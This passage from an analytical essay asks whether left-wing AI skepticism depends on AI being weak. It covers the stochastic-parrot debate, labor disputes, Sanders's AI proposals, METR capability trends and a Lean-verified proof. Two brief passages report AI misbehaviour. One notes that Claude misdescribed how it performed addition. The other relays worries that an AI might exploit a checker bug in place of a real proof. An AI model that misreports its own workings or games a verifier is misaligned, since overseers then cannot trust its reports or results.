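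*On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) approaches the question through the philosopher Gottlob Frege's distinction between sense and reference. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to the planet Venus, but they differ in sense, roughly the way each phrase presents the planet. A text-only model has no meaning if meaning is only reference, but it may have some if meaning includes sense.

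*The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) finds Bender and Koller's proof convincing under some mainstream definitions of meaning, but notes an odd consequence. A translation program could build a rich internal model of the world from text alone and consult it for every sentence, yet still have no access to meaning in their sense.

The charge of circularity is slightly overstated, though. Defining meaning as a link to the outside world does not settle whether a clever enough reader could work out that link from text. The third premise is that no reader could, and this could be false.

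### What today's models learn from

The premise that a language model learns only from text was true of GPT-2 but is not true of the chatbots most people use now. According to Gyges, every major frontier model since GPT-4 in 2023 has also learned from images or other data besides text. Later training on human ratings and on checkable problems, such as code and mathematical proofs, also goes beyond text. This training uses reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring attempts more likely.

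Models also act and see the results. The journalist Kelsey Piper describes a case in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*. She was using Claude to modify a video game when the game crashed. Claude found her screenshot of the error message, read it and fixed the problem.

Bender and Koller allowed for much of this in 2020. They wrote that a system could conceivably learn meaning from text combined with grounding data, which connects words to something else. They accepted that unit tests, which specify the output a piece of code should give for a certain input, could provide partial grounding in Java. By their standard, a model trained on such tests has learned from more than form. But they claimed only that a system could learn as much meaning as the data represents, so how much meaning such a model has learned remains open.

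Piper goes further and says it is false that these systems just predict the next word. She typed "who was the president in 1880" into GPT-2, which had been through only the first stage of training, and it continued the sentence with invented history instead of answering. A reader commented on her essay that later training only shifts the probabilities, and that every chatbot still predicts one token after another. The reader is right about the output, but the octopus argument concerns what a model learns from, which changes in the later stages of training. Piper's comparison also exaggerates the difference, since GPT-2 is a very weak model, as she admits.

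Bender has not withdrawn the argument. Bender (2026), slides from a February lecture, repeats it about "GPT-3 et al", whose only input is form. AInauten's *Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on "Stochastic Parrots"* (2026) summarizes an interview in which she says the phrase was not an insult and was never a label for all AI, only for language models that generate synthetic text. The narrower claim still covers ChatGPT and Claude, and it does not answer the objection about images and feedback.

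At least one of her fellow critics now prefers a different metaphor for agentic systems, in which models work together on a task. Cybernetic Forests' *on flocks* describes "stepping back from the stochastic parrot frame" for these systems and proposes "stochastic flocks" instead.

### What researchers find inside models

Experiments can partly test whether text contains enough information about the world. A language model represents each word as an embedding, a long list of numbers, and words with similar uses get similar lists. A vision model does the same for pictures. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reviews evidence that a linear transformation, roughly a rotation and stretching of one set of lists, can turn word embeddings into picture embeddings accurately enough to retrieve the right visual concept, even though the two models were trained separately, one on text and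 the other on images. Gyges cites a 2024 study by Huh and colleagues which found that such matches get closer as models grow. If a language model had learned only superficial habits of wording, there would be no reason to expect its concepts to be arranged like a vision model's.

A match of this kind still does not amount to reference. A street plan can match a town's shape exactly without showing which town it is. Researchers usually need some known pairs of words and pictures to fit the transformation, so a person supplies the first links. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) uses the term "text-boundedness challenge" for the underlying worry that a text-only model lacks the right causal connections to things outside language. The evidence therefore weakens the third premise without refuting it. Text carries much more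 of the world's structure than the octopus story suggests, but it may not be enough to connect that structure to the things themselves.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced, step by step, how Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model activated an internal representation of Texas and used it to reach Austin. When the researchers replaced Texas with California inside the model, it answered Sacramento. The model also picked rhyming words for a line of verse before it wrote the line. These results don't prove understanding in Bender and Koller's sense, but they show that the model did not produce these answers "haphazardly".

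### Whether a machine has to understand

For policy, it matters more whether a system without understanding would also be bad at its work. Bender and Koller predict that a system trained only on form would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test". *To Dissect an Octopus*, an analysis of the paper and of the debate at the conference where it appeared, points out that this prediction is weak because it doesn't specify which test will expose the system or when. Bender herself wrote in the conference chat that the point was to show what the octopus's input lacks, and not really whether it could fool A. Both the prediction and her comment are compatible with a system that does office work well for twenty years.

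Bender and Koller even accept that some skilled work may not require understanding. They write that if models trained only on text learned to translate as well as specially trained systems, this would show that a machine can translate accurately without understanding either the original sentence or its translation. The same could then be true of other jobs.

They did worse when they made a specific prediction. They asked GPT-2 to complete "Three plus five equals" five times, got no correct answer, and suggested that the problem was beyond "any pure LM". When the blogger Gwern Branwen tried their arithmetic questions on GPT-3, released the same year, it answered correctly, although it needed some coaxing to give sensible advice about the bear. *To Dissect an Octopus* adds that GPT-2 was trained to produce likely continuations of web text, which are often untrue, so its wrong answers did not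 show that it was incapable of arithmetic.

*The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) takes a middle position, conceding that a text-only model could not recognize a real bear but arguing that it could in principle master language about as well as a person. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* adds that the form-and-meaning argument does not justify strong predictions about models trained on more than text prediction.

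Skeptics have often claimed more than Bender and Koller's 2020 argument can support. In a November 2024 lecture, reported in The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'*, Bender said that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared using one to asking a Magic 8 ball. But a Magic 8 ball picks from the same few replies whatever the question is. The comparison is also hard to reconcile with Bender and Koller's earlier statement that what language models learn is "very useful in applications".

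The essayist Freddie deBoer uses the parrot argument inconsistently. In *The Rage of the AI Guy*, he writes that "it doesn't matter what LLMs can do", because the argument correctly describes how they work. He then says ChatGPT lost at chess to a 1978 game console because it cannot reason. But if LLMs' successes don't count against the argument, he can't use their failures to support it. He also mentions that chatbots usually deny being able to reason when asked. Lindsey and colleagues found, however, that Claude added two numbers by one method but, when asked, described the one taught in schools, so a model's account of itself is poor evidence for either side.

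*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* explains why such disputes rarely end. The name "stochastic parrot" covers several claims, such as that models only follow statistical transitions between symbols or that they are not robust, so a critic who loses on one can move to another without noticing.

Matthew Scherer, a fellow at the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, explicitly infers what language models can't do from how they work. In *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*, he argues that a language model predicts what its user expects to hear and has no concept of truth. He concludes that its errors are permanent, that it is unfit for work where accuracy matters, and that fears of mass job losses are as speculative as fears of extinction. The claim that errors are permanent is the weak point, because a model trained on problems with checkable answers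 is rewarded for being right, not for merely sounding right. Even a permanent error rate might be low enough for employers, who already tolerate errors from people.

### Who profits from the belief

The argument about power and money starts with how AI is sold. In *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna call "AI" a marketing term for at least five kinds of automation: making decisions about people, classifying data, recommending things, transcribing or translating, and generating text and images. They argue that selling all of these under one name makes each look smarter, so someone impressed by a chatbot may accept software that decides who gets welfare benefits. They advise people to ask exactly what a system automates. Critics need this advice too, because an error by face-recognition software is not evidence about language models.

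Bender and Hanna describe the con as taking other people's creative work, data and labor and replacing good services with imitations. Customers buy the imitations because they fear being left behind. Managers worry about competitors, and teachers worry that their students will be unprepared for work. Meanwhile, stable careers turn into gig work and governments cut staff. Bender and Hanna accept some uses, such as spell-checkers and software that shows radiologists which part of a scan needs a closer look.

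Like the critics of the 2023 extinction statement, they consider talk of catastrophe part of the sales pitch. At a Senate forum in late 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, asked the participants for their p(doom), the probability they assigned to AI destroying humanity. Bender and Hanna call this language "a ruse" that hides daily harms. One of their examples is the case of Robert Williams, a Black man whom Detroit police arrested in front of his young daughters because of a false face match.

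Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, had already named this pattern "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay. The term describes criticism that accepts a seller's claims about a product but presents them as frightening. For example, a critic who warns that an app can control people's minds is repeating what its makers tell advertisers. Vinsel's idea is a good reason to stop taking facts from press releases, but it cannot show that a warning is false. If a chemical company boasts that its pesticide kills everything, a critic who repeats the claim in alarm may be right.

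Cory Doctorow argues that people can lose their jobs to AI even if it does those jobs badly. His 2025 lecture *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Criticizing AI* defines a centaur as a person whom a machine assists and a reverse centaur as a person who has to assist a machine. A hospital could buy AI to give its radiologists a second opinion, which would cost more but catch more tumors. Doctorow thinks the real sales pitch is that the hospital can dismiss most of its radiologists. The few who remain would have to approve the machine's readings faster than anyone can do it carefully, and take the blame when it misses a tumor. To make this sale, the AI company only has to convince an executive that the software can do the job.

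DeBoer asks why the public, which earns nothing from the sale, believes the promises. He answers that many people are deeply dissatisfied with modern life and have stopped expecting gradual improvement, and that everyone is inclined to think their own time is the most important in history. He sees an old religious hope in predictions that AI will end aging. His examples of earlier hopes include the exaggerated expectations for the Human Genome Project and a Xhosa girl's promise to her people in southern Africa that killing their cattle would bring renewal. They believed her, and the killing caused a famine.

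This may well explain why some people believe in AI too readily, but it has no bearing on whether they are wrong. Skeptics can have comforting motives too, as Newton alleged. DeBoer's demand for visible change is a better argument. He points out that cars had transformed the American landscape within 25 years of becoming a mass product, and says he will be impressed when someone can show him changes on that scale. ChatGPT was released in 2022, so the same 25-year period would end in 2047.

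### The bubble

Scherer thinks the greatest danger from AI is financial. The eight most valuable American companies make up nearly 40% of the S&P 500 stock index, and all of them have bet heavily on AI. Companies are borrowing more and more to build data centers, partly from lightly regulated private lenders, and many of the loans come due within a few years. If AI earns money more slowly than investors expect, borrowers may be unable to repay. A crash would hurt workers and retirees who never chose to bet on AI. Scherer stresses that this could happen even if AI eventually transforms the economy, because the profits could come too late to repay the loans.

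He also thinks politicians make a strategic mistake when they accept that AI is about to transform everything, as he says even Bernie Sanders does. Accepting that premise, he argues, limits the debate to conclusions that follow from it, which favors the industry. He wants politicians to reject the premise publicly.

The strategic argument is weaker than the financial one. Scherer says that deferring to the premise would make sense if it had merit, so this argument depends on his view of the technology. People also draw different conclusions from the premise. Executives infer that governments should not interfere, while unions that expect AI to replace their members demand bargaining rights over it. Scherer is right that belief in rapid change can help the industry, for example when officials treat AI as a race that the country must win, but a politician can reject that view without denying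 what AI can do.

### Which conclusions depend on the technology

The table sorts the skeptics' main conclusions by whether they require AI to be weak.

| Conclusion | Held by | Does it require AI to be weak? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody should use language models where accuracy matters | Scherer | Yes. Their errors must stay too frequent or too costly |
| Fears of mass job losses are speculative | Scherer | Largely. Strong AI would make the losses more plausible, though laws or slow adoption could prevent them |
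| Talk of extinction is a ruse | Bender and Hanna | Yes, as a claim that the danger is imaginary |
| Workers will have to take the blame for a machine's mistakes | Doctorow | Partly. The machine must make enough mistakes to need someone to blame |
| Employers use the threat of AI to cut pay and speed up work | Scherer | No. The threat works if workers believe it, and better if it is true |
| Companies take creative work and data without fair payment | Bender and Hanna | No |
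| A crash could ruin people who never invested in AI by choice | Scherer | No. Revenue only has to arrive later than the debts |

None of the conclusions marked "no" requires a view on whether language models understand anything, so a person could agree with Manning about meaning and still agree with Scherer about debt.

Even the conclusions marked "yes" strictly depend only on AI performing badly, not on the octopus thought experiment. A lack of understanding is only one possible cause of bad performance, so a skeptic could drop Bender and Koller's theory and argue from measured error rates, which would make the argument easier to test.

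Some of the harms in *The AI Con* happen because the technology works. Bender and Hanna describe apps that make fake nude pictures of real people, which teenagers use to harass classmates, and the pictures hurt because they look real. Gyges likewise says that students can cheat with language models because the essays are often good enough to hand in, and that China's government uses models in minority languages to watch ethnic minorities at home and abroad.

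## Left-wing arguments that do not depend on AI being weak

Some people on the left think AI's capabilities hardly matter, because employers can use it against workers either way. Others expect AI to become extremely powerful and think this makes left-wing demands more urgent. Neither argument relies on Bender and Koller's octopus thought experiment, which they used to argue that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning.

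### What managers can do with a machine

Brian Merchant, a technology journalist who wrote *Blood in the Machine*, a sympathetic history of the Luddites, argues that management's power matters more than a machine's capability. In *A Luddite’s Guide to the AI Economy* (Bateman and Merchant, 2026), a podcast interview, he says that through 200 years of automation the question has been "what can management do with it", not really whether a machine was powerful enough to replace somebody.

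Merchant's example is the English stocking trade in the early 1800s. Skilled knitters made each stocking in one piece. A machine called the wide frame let less skilled workers make pieces of cloth quickly and stitch them together. These stockings were cheap but fell apart sooner. The law required a seven-year apprenticeship in the cloth trades, but the factory owners ignored it. When the workers asked Parliament to enforce the rules, Parliament abolished them. In Merchant's account, the wide frame was not a great technical advance, and the harm came from how the owners used it.

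Merchant sees the same pattern in the stories that hundreds of workers have sent him for a series called "AI Killed My Job", though he admits that this sample is partly self-selecting. Translators are paid less to correct machine output, because employers can say that editing takes less skill. Illustrators lose routine commissions, such as pictures for a company's internal presentations, where a client will accept something 60% or 70% as good. In Hayes's *The AI Boom Is a Corporate Project. It Can Be Disrupted*, he adds that a boss can always answer a request for a raise by mentioning that AI might do the job instead.

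These examples show that a machine can hurt professionals without matching them, but not that capability is irrelevant. The wide frame ruined knitters because people bought its stockings, and a client who accepts a picture 60% as good would probably refuse one 10% as good. Jon Bateman, who interviewed Merchant, raised the related difficulty that if companies are only using AI as an excuse for layoffs they already wanted, and the technology then fails, the practice should end fairly quickly. Merchant answered that he would not call AI useless, since it can write decent routine code. He does not know whether it will be central or peripheral to the average office in ten years.

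Merchant's reply to Kagan-Kans, *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*, is about public opinion. He points out that Americans tell pollsters they are more concerned than enthusiastic about AI, that local coalitions often stop data centers, and that laws to restrain AI have won majority support in New York, Colorado and California. He credits much of this to left-liberal criticism, and suspects that people who call the left ignorant want to change the terms of a debate they are losing. Events since then have mostly supported his argument. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) reports that voters passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data centers in the November 2026 midterms.

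But Kagan-Kans complained that left-wing writers misjudge AI, and a popular movement can still be mistaken. It is also unclear how much of the movement's popularity is due to the left. Merchant himself concedes that AI executives have helped by telling everyone they intend to automate the world's jobs.

### What workers have won so far

Merchant's best examples come from labor disputes. Hollywood's writers struck from May to September 2023, and its actors from July to November. Both wanted limits on AI, among other things. Under the writers' contract, AI cannot count as a writer. A studio that gives a writer an AI-generated draft must disclose this and cannot use the draft as a reason to reduce the writer's credit or pay. Studios cannot force writers to use AI, but writers may use it if the studio agrees. The contract did not settle whether studios may train AI on writers' scripts. The actors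 won the right to consent and be paid before studios make digital replicas of them.

Other unions have made similar agreements. *The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers* (2025), a report by Bernie Sanders's minority staff on the Senate Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee, lists several. Dockworkers on both coasts negotiated protections against automation. Video game testers at ZeniMax, a Microsoft subsidiary, got a commitment that the company would use AI to raise their productivity and satisfaction without harming them.

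California's "No Robo Bosses" bill was meant to protect workers who have no union contract. It would have barred employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire someone and required them to tell workers in writing that they use such software. The legislature passed it in 2025, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October, objecting that its notice rules were unfocused and covered harmless tools.

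None of these terms depends on how good AI is. A screenwriter keeps full credit for reworking a machine's draft whether the draft is terrible or excellent. But the terms become harder to win as AI improves. A strike hurts a studio because the studio cannot make shows without writers, and if software could write the shows, the studio could wait out the strike. A union that expects rapid progress therefore has good reason to bargain early.

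### Bracy's warning to her own side

Catherine Bracy of TechEquity, an advocacy group that leads a coalition of more than 40 left-leaning organizations in California, writes that whether AI is close to matching human intelligence "doesn't really matter. At least not politically", because it is already reshaping society. In that respect she goes further than Merchant, but she mostly sides with Kagan-Kans because she thinks dismissing AI is a political liability.

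Her reason is that the left needs a persuasive story about what it means to be human to win limits on corporate power and protections for workers. Conservatives begin with people's children, relationships and sense of self, while progressives tend to talk about "algorithmic bias" and "surveillance capitalism", which don't move most people. Someone who has already called the technology unimportant also cannot tell a convincing story about how it threatens human life. Bracy makes exceptions for Sanders, Senator Chris Murphy and Pete Buttigieg, but says that advocacy groups have not taken up their arguments consistently. She also complains that groups like hers have less money than those on the right or in AI safety.

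Much of this is personal impression. She says the most compelling case for regulating AI that she has heard came from Steve Bannon, and that she was deeply moved by the conference that produced the Pro-Human AI Declaration, where she had never met 97% of the people in the room. Her claim that capability does not matter applies only to the question of human-level AI. She still takes AI to be capable enough to matter, writing that TechEquity's agenda assumes it will have "profound ramifications for society and the economy".

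### Sanders and the end of work

Bernie Sanders assumes that AI will be powerful. In *AI must benefit everyone, not just a handful of billionaires*, an October 2025 op-ed for Fox News, he wrote that "everybody agrees" AI and robotics will transform the country and the world, and that the disagreement is about who will benefit and who will be hurt. Scherer and Bender do not agree that AI will be this transformative, which is why some of the sharpest criticism of Sanders comes from the left.

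His staff's report, published the same month, proposed a 32-hour week with no loss of pay and a "robot tax" to help workers harmed by AI. Large companies would also have to give workers at least 20% of their stock and let them elect at least 45% of the board. Merchant says that people in the Luddites' time proposed a similar tax on the extra cloth that machines produced, with the money to be spent on displaced workers.

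By December 2025 Sanders was also warning in The Guardian that a superintelligent AI might replace humans in control of the planet. The following spring he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for a moratorium on new data centers, which Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* called "not a well-thought-out piece of legislation". In June he introduced a bill to give the public half of the largest AI companies. In September he and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill to ban superintelligence and create a federal agency to oversee advanced AI, according to PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The bill would also pause work on other advanced systems until new safeguards are in place, Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) reports.

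Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech at the beginning of December 2026. Gioino (2026) notes in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that only the president can formally declare one. But Sanders will have a Senate majority behind him when he tries again in January.

In that speech, Giella reports, Sanders conceded that the experts' fears might be misplaced but said he would "rather be safe than sorry". This argument for a ban requires only a chance of disaster large enough to outweigh the ban's downsides, not a confident forecast. It will not persuade someone who thinks that chance is near zero, or who expects advanced AI to cure many diseases.

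### Where the 97 million jobs came from

Senator Bernie Sanders's estimate of job losses is much weaker than his precautionary argument. His staff asked ChatGPT to go through the federal government's catalogue of job descriptions and predict which tasks AI and automation could perform. From this they concluded that up to 97 million American jobs could disappear in ten years, which is about 60% of all jobs in a country with roughly 160 million workers. The losses could include 89% of fast food and counter jobs, 64% of accountants' jobs and 40% of registered nurses' jobs.

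Scherer objects that nobody should use a language model to make public policy. In *Bernie Sanders Falls for Mathy-Maths and Doomer Gloom*, a newsletter from Bender and Hanna's podcast, Muldowney (2025) adds that the staff quoted Elon Musk, McKinsey and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, but talked to no workers facing displacement. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, also criticizes the method. Its *Bernie Sanders’ Worker Dystopia* (2025) calls the method fundamentally flawed because it relies on a Labor Department ranking of how complex each occupation's tasks are. ITIF also points out that about 6% of American workers already lose their jobs every year when employers downsize or close.

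Sanders does not appear to have answered Scherer. The closest thing to a defense is in the report itself, where Senate HELP Committee minority staff say that "no one knows exactly what will happen" and call the estimate "one potential future" in which corporations push ahead aggressively. They also disclose where the number came from and mention ChatGPT's limitations.

Scherer is right about the number, even if he is wrong about language models. Excelling at checkable problems doesn't give a model any special ability to predict what employers will decide in 2035. The exercise also conflates tasks that AI might be able to do with jobs that employers will eliminate. Many things can keep employers from replacing workers even when AI could do the tasks, including laws, customers' preferences and the cost of robots.

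Sanders's proposals do not depend on the number. Muldowney rejects it but supports the 32-hour week, profit-sharing, the robot tax, bigger unions and the return of pensions. The number matters more to the case for urgency, because Congress would have less reason to adopt all of these proposals at once if it expected slow change.

### Socialists who expect abundance or catastrophe

The journalist Garrison Lovely gave a socialist account of extinction risk in "Can Humanity Survive AI?", a 2024 essay in the magazine Jacobin. He thinks the drive for profit pushes companies to build systems that they may be unable to control. He sees the important conflict as the one between those companies and everyone else, which puts people who worry about discrimination on the same side as people who worry about extinction. His argument gets stronger as AI becomes more capable. Its weak point is that governments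 can also race to build dangerous technology, as they did with nuclear weapons, so removing the profit motive would not necessarily remove the danger.

Aaron Bastani is more hopeful. In *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019), he argues that automation and cheap solar power could make many goods so cheap to produce that scarcity largely disappears. Private owners would then have to keep goods artificially scarce to keep profiting from them. He wants the public to receive the benefit through free housing, transport, education and health care. Unlike the skeptics' position, his depends on machines being capable enough to create that abundance. Gita Jackson, in Aftermath, calls the idea "incredibly optimistic" and says that AI is producing something closer to *Cyberpunk 2077*, a video game set in a city dominated by corporations. Jackson's objection concerns who owns the machines, which Bastani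 wants to change.

In *Can we escape AI slavery?*, Yanis Varoufakis (2026), the left-wing economist and former Greek finance minister, argues that AI is both a bubble that will burst and a technology whose doubters will soon be proved wrong, so people should stop choosing between the two views. Scherer's financial warning and Sanders's demands can therefore belong to the same program.

### Three demands at 5% and at 80%

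If capability does not matter, a left-wing demand should look much the same whether AI can do 5% of paid work or 80%. The table shows roughly how the scale differs. It assumes that 160 million people work and that everyone whose work AI can do loses their job, so the numbers are upper limits. It uses a wage of $17 an hour, the minimum that Sanders's staff propose, or about $35,000 a year for full-time work.

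| | AI can do 5% | AI can do 80% |
|---|---|---|
| People out of work | 8 million | 128 million |
| Yearly wages if the government employs them all | $283 billion | $4.5 trillion |
| Size of a public fund that could pay those wages from a 5% yearly return | $5.7 trillion | $91 trillion |

**Notice before automated dismissal.** American law already requires large employers to give 60 days' warning of mass layoffs. Sanders's staff want to extend this to smaller layoffs and make companies report when automation is the cause. The same rule would serve a different purpose in each case. At 5%, it would give workers two months to look for another job. At 80%, there might be few jobs to look for, and the reports would mainly help the government track how fast work is disappearing. They would also help expose "AI washing", in which a company blames AI for layoffs it wanted anyway.

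The demand that workers be told when software is deciding whom to fire, as in the California bill, depends even less on how capable AI is. A crude scoring program can get people fired unfairly, and a person might want a human to review the decision of even a very accurate one. Of the three demands, the demand for notice fits Merchant's argument best.

Under a **job guarantee**, the government offers paid work to anyone who wants it. Sanders's staff did not include one in their 2025 proposals. What the policy would involve depends on how capable AI is. If machines could do 5% of tasks, it would be a large but recognizable public program, with plenty of useful work left for people. If they could do 80%, the government would have to employ most of the workforce. It could crowd people into the remaining fifth of tasks, or pay them to do what a machine does more cheaply, which some may prefer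 for dignity's sake. Otherwise it would be paying people an income on the condition that they show up. Amodei thinks that large, permanent displacement would probably require long-term income support for much of the labor force, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). The money would also have to come from somewhere other than taxes on wages.

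**Public ownership of AI companies.** Senator Bernie Sanders's June bill would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in stock, on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. A public fund would hold the shares and could not sell them. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the senator's office, estimates that paying out 5% a year would give every American more than $1,000. It justifies the plan by saying that AI rests on humanity's collective knowledge and creative work, a reason that does not depend on how capable AI is.

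The payments depend on how capable AI becomes. They would come from company dividends, and Sanders acknowledges that many AI companies are not profitable yet. A 5% payout from a $7 trillion fund would be $350 billion, enough to pay for the job guarantee if AI replaced 5% of jobs. But investors value these companies so highly because they expect AI to do far more, so if it stalled at 5%, the fund would probably be worth much less. If AI replaced 80% of jobs, $1,000 would be little help to someone who had lost a $35,000 wage, and the fund would have to be about thirteen times larger to replace that wage. Sanders told reporters that the payment "will probably go up as AI becomes more prosperous", Gizmodo reports. His office says that companies would bear any losses. Taxpayers would not have bought the shares, but people who had come to rely on the payments would still lose them.

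Under Sanders's plan, a seven-member commission, nominated by the president from lists that Congress provides and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the public's shares and could block harmful decisions. The commission would influence an important industry if AI can do 5% of paid work, and most of the economy if it can do 80%. Greater AI capability therefore makes public control more valuable, but also more dangerous if a president fills the commission with loyalists. Sharing the profits has support well beyond the left. OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund, and President Trump has suggested that the public could become "a partner" in AI companies. Sanders's version adds the power to block decisions, and he says in NPR's *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI* that Sam Altman was "not enthusiastic" about it when they met.

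The fund could also work against Sanders's proposed pause. People who live partly on AI dividends have a financial reason to oppose anything that slows the companies down, and their number will grow as AI takes more jobs.

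## What the record of AI progress shows about the skeptics' predictions

Bender and Koller's claim about meaning sets no date by which it could be proved wrong. But skeptics have also made predictions that events can test, about how fast AI would improve, whether it would help employers and whether the investment would pay off. Many of these predictions have no deadline, so someone who said progress would stall can always say that it hasn't stalled yet. Even so, what has happened can be compared with what skeptics led readers to expect. AI companies and people who fear advanced AI have made predictions too, and some of the dates they gave passed before the technology was ready.

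### Fourteen months after the predicted stall

The n+1 editorial "Large Language Muddle", which RealClearBooks excerpted on September 18, 2025 (*Large Language Muddle*, 2025), predicted that AI would stall and that the bubble would burst. It took some of AI's effects seriously, and opened with the threat of mass unemployment among copywriters, translators and illustrators. But it also called AI "the weak, narrow, crude machine" (quoted in hsu.cy, 2025).

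Others also expected progress to stall. In November 2024, Gary Marcus announced that language models had reached a point of diminishing returns (Marcus, in *CONFIRMED*). In August 2025, the computer scientist Cal Newport explained why a stall seemed likely (Newport, in *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*). GPT-3 and GPT-4 had improved because they were bigger and had learned from more text, but after GPT-4 the companies found that this method was bringing smaller gains. Skeptics were right about that method but underestimated the later stages of training, in which models practice on problems with checkable answers.

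The best-known measure of progress since then comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it works. METR pays skilled professionals to do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

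Here p is the model's chance of completing a task, t is the time a human expert needs for it, and b sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, h, is the value of t at which the model succeeds half the time.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. According to a forum post, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), it reached 80% success only on tasks of about 25 minutes. Those two points put b at about 0.8, which implies that GPT-5 would complete roughly a quarter of eight-hour tasks.

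A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, not how long the model works alone, as people often assume. The model usually finishes much faster. A model with that horizon can't necessarily do every two-hour job, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. The people METR times are also new to the project, like a freelancer on the first day, and someone who knows the project would often be faster.

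The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) puts it at about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. By May 2026 METR had warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours, so it added harder ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now reach up to 27 hours on these.

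Progress has also sped up. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated that the horizon had historically doubled about every 210 days, then every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. METR's November 2026 figure for the doubling time is 3.6 months, or about 110 days.

The individual horizons are quite uncertain, with Cotra giving a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The trend is more certain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but none of the errors tested changed the doubling time by as much as 10%.

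A second METR study examined progress inside Anthropic. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), it found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If that is right, progress at one leading company began to accelerate about a month after N+1 said it would stall. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the finding properly.

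Skeptics can find better support in data on how AI companies use their own models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their internal work with time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart. The extrapolation gives the best models in September 2026 a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the horizon implied by OpenAI's figures (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the one implied by Google's (about 9 minutes).

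Naam's extrapolation starts from a different benchmark index, which he converts into METR's hours, so part of the gap may come from the conversion. Critics also told him that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible and that Anthropic may be well ahead of both companies. But the gap is too large for these problems to explain easily, and it suggests that METR's tasks are much tidier than ordinary work. Naam argues that real-world ability has grown far more slowly than forecasters expected, not that it has stalled.

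### Whether errors can be reduced

Scherer claims that a language model's errors are permanent, and he extends this claim to agents, which he describes as models linked together or connected to other software. He thinks agents often repeat and amplify errors instead of catching them.

If Scherer means that error rates cannot fall, the METR data show otherwise. GPT-5 failed half the time on tasks of 2 hours 17 minutes. Opus 4.6, released six months later, would fail about 21% of the time on tasks of that length, given its 12-hour horizon and assuming that success drops with task length at the same rate for both models. If Scherer means only that errors will never disappear entirely, he may be right.

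A counterexample to his remark about agents came on November 20, 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which extends the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … to nearly all complex numbers s. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros. In 1859, Riemann conjectured that every other zero has real part 1/2. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that this gives the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value.

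Alpöge published no conventional paper, only a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Such a proof could still mislead people if it proved the wrong statement or exploited a bug in the checker. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers ruled this out within a day:

- The statement comes from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had already vetted it.
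- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched Mathlib's statement exactly.
- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also found that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, so it relied on no extra assumptions. One of the checkers, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. Its creator, Joachim Breitner, recalls in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that some people had begun to worry that an AI would look for a bug in Lean instead of writing the proof, although he has never seen one try this without being asked.

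Claude very probably made many mistakes, but Lean would have rejected them. An unreliable model connected to a reliable checker can therefore produce a result in which nobody can find an error. This counts against Scherer more than against Marcus. Marcus had said only that hallucinations have no principled solution in systems without "explicit tools to reason over those facts", and Lean is such a tool. Most work has no comparable tool. No program can certify, for example, that a legal brief is persuasive or a news story fair, so the model's own error rate still matters for these tasks.

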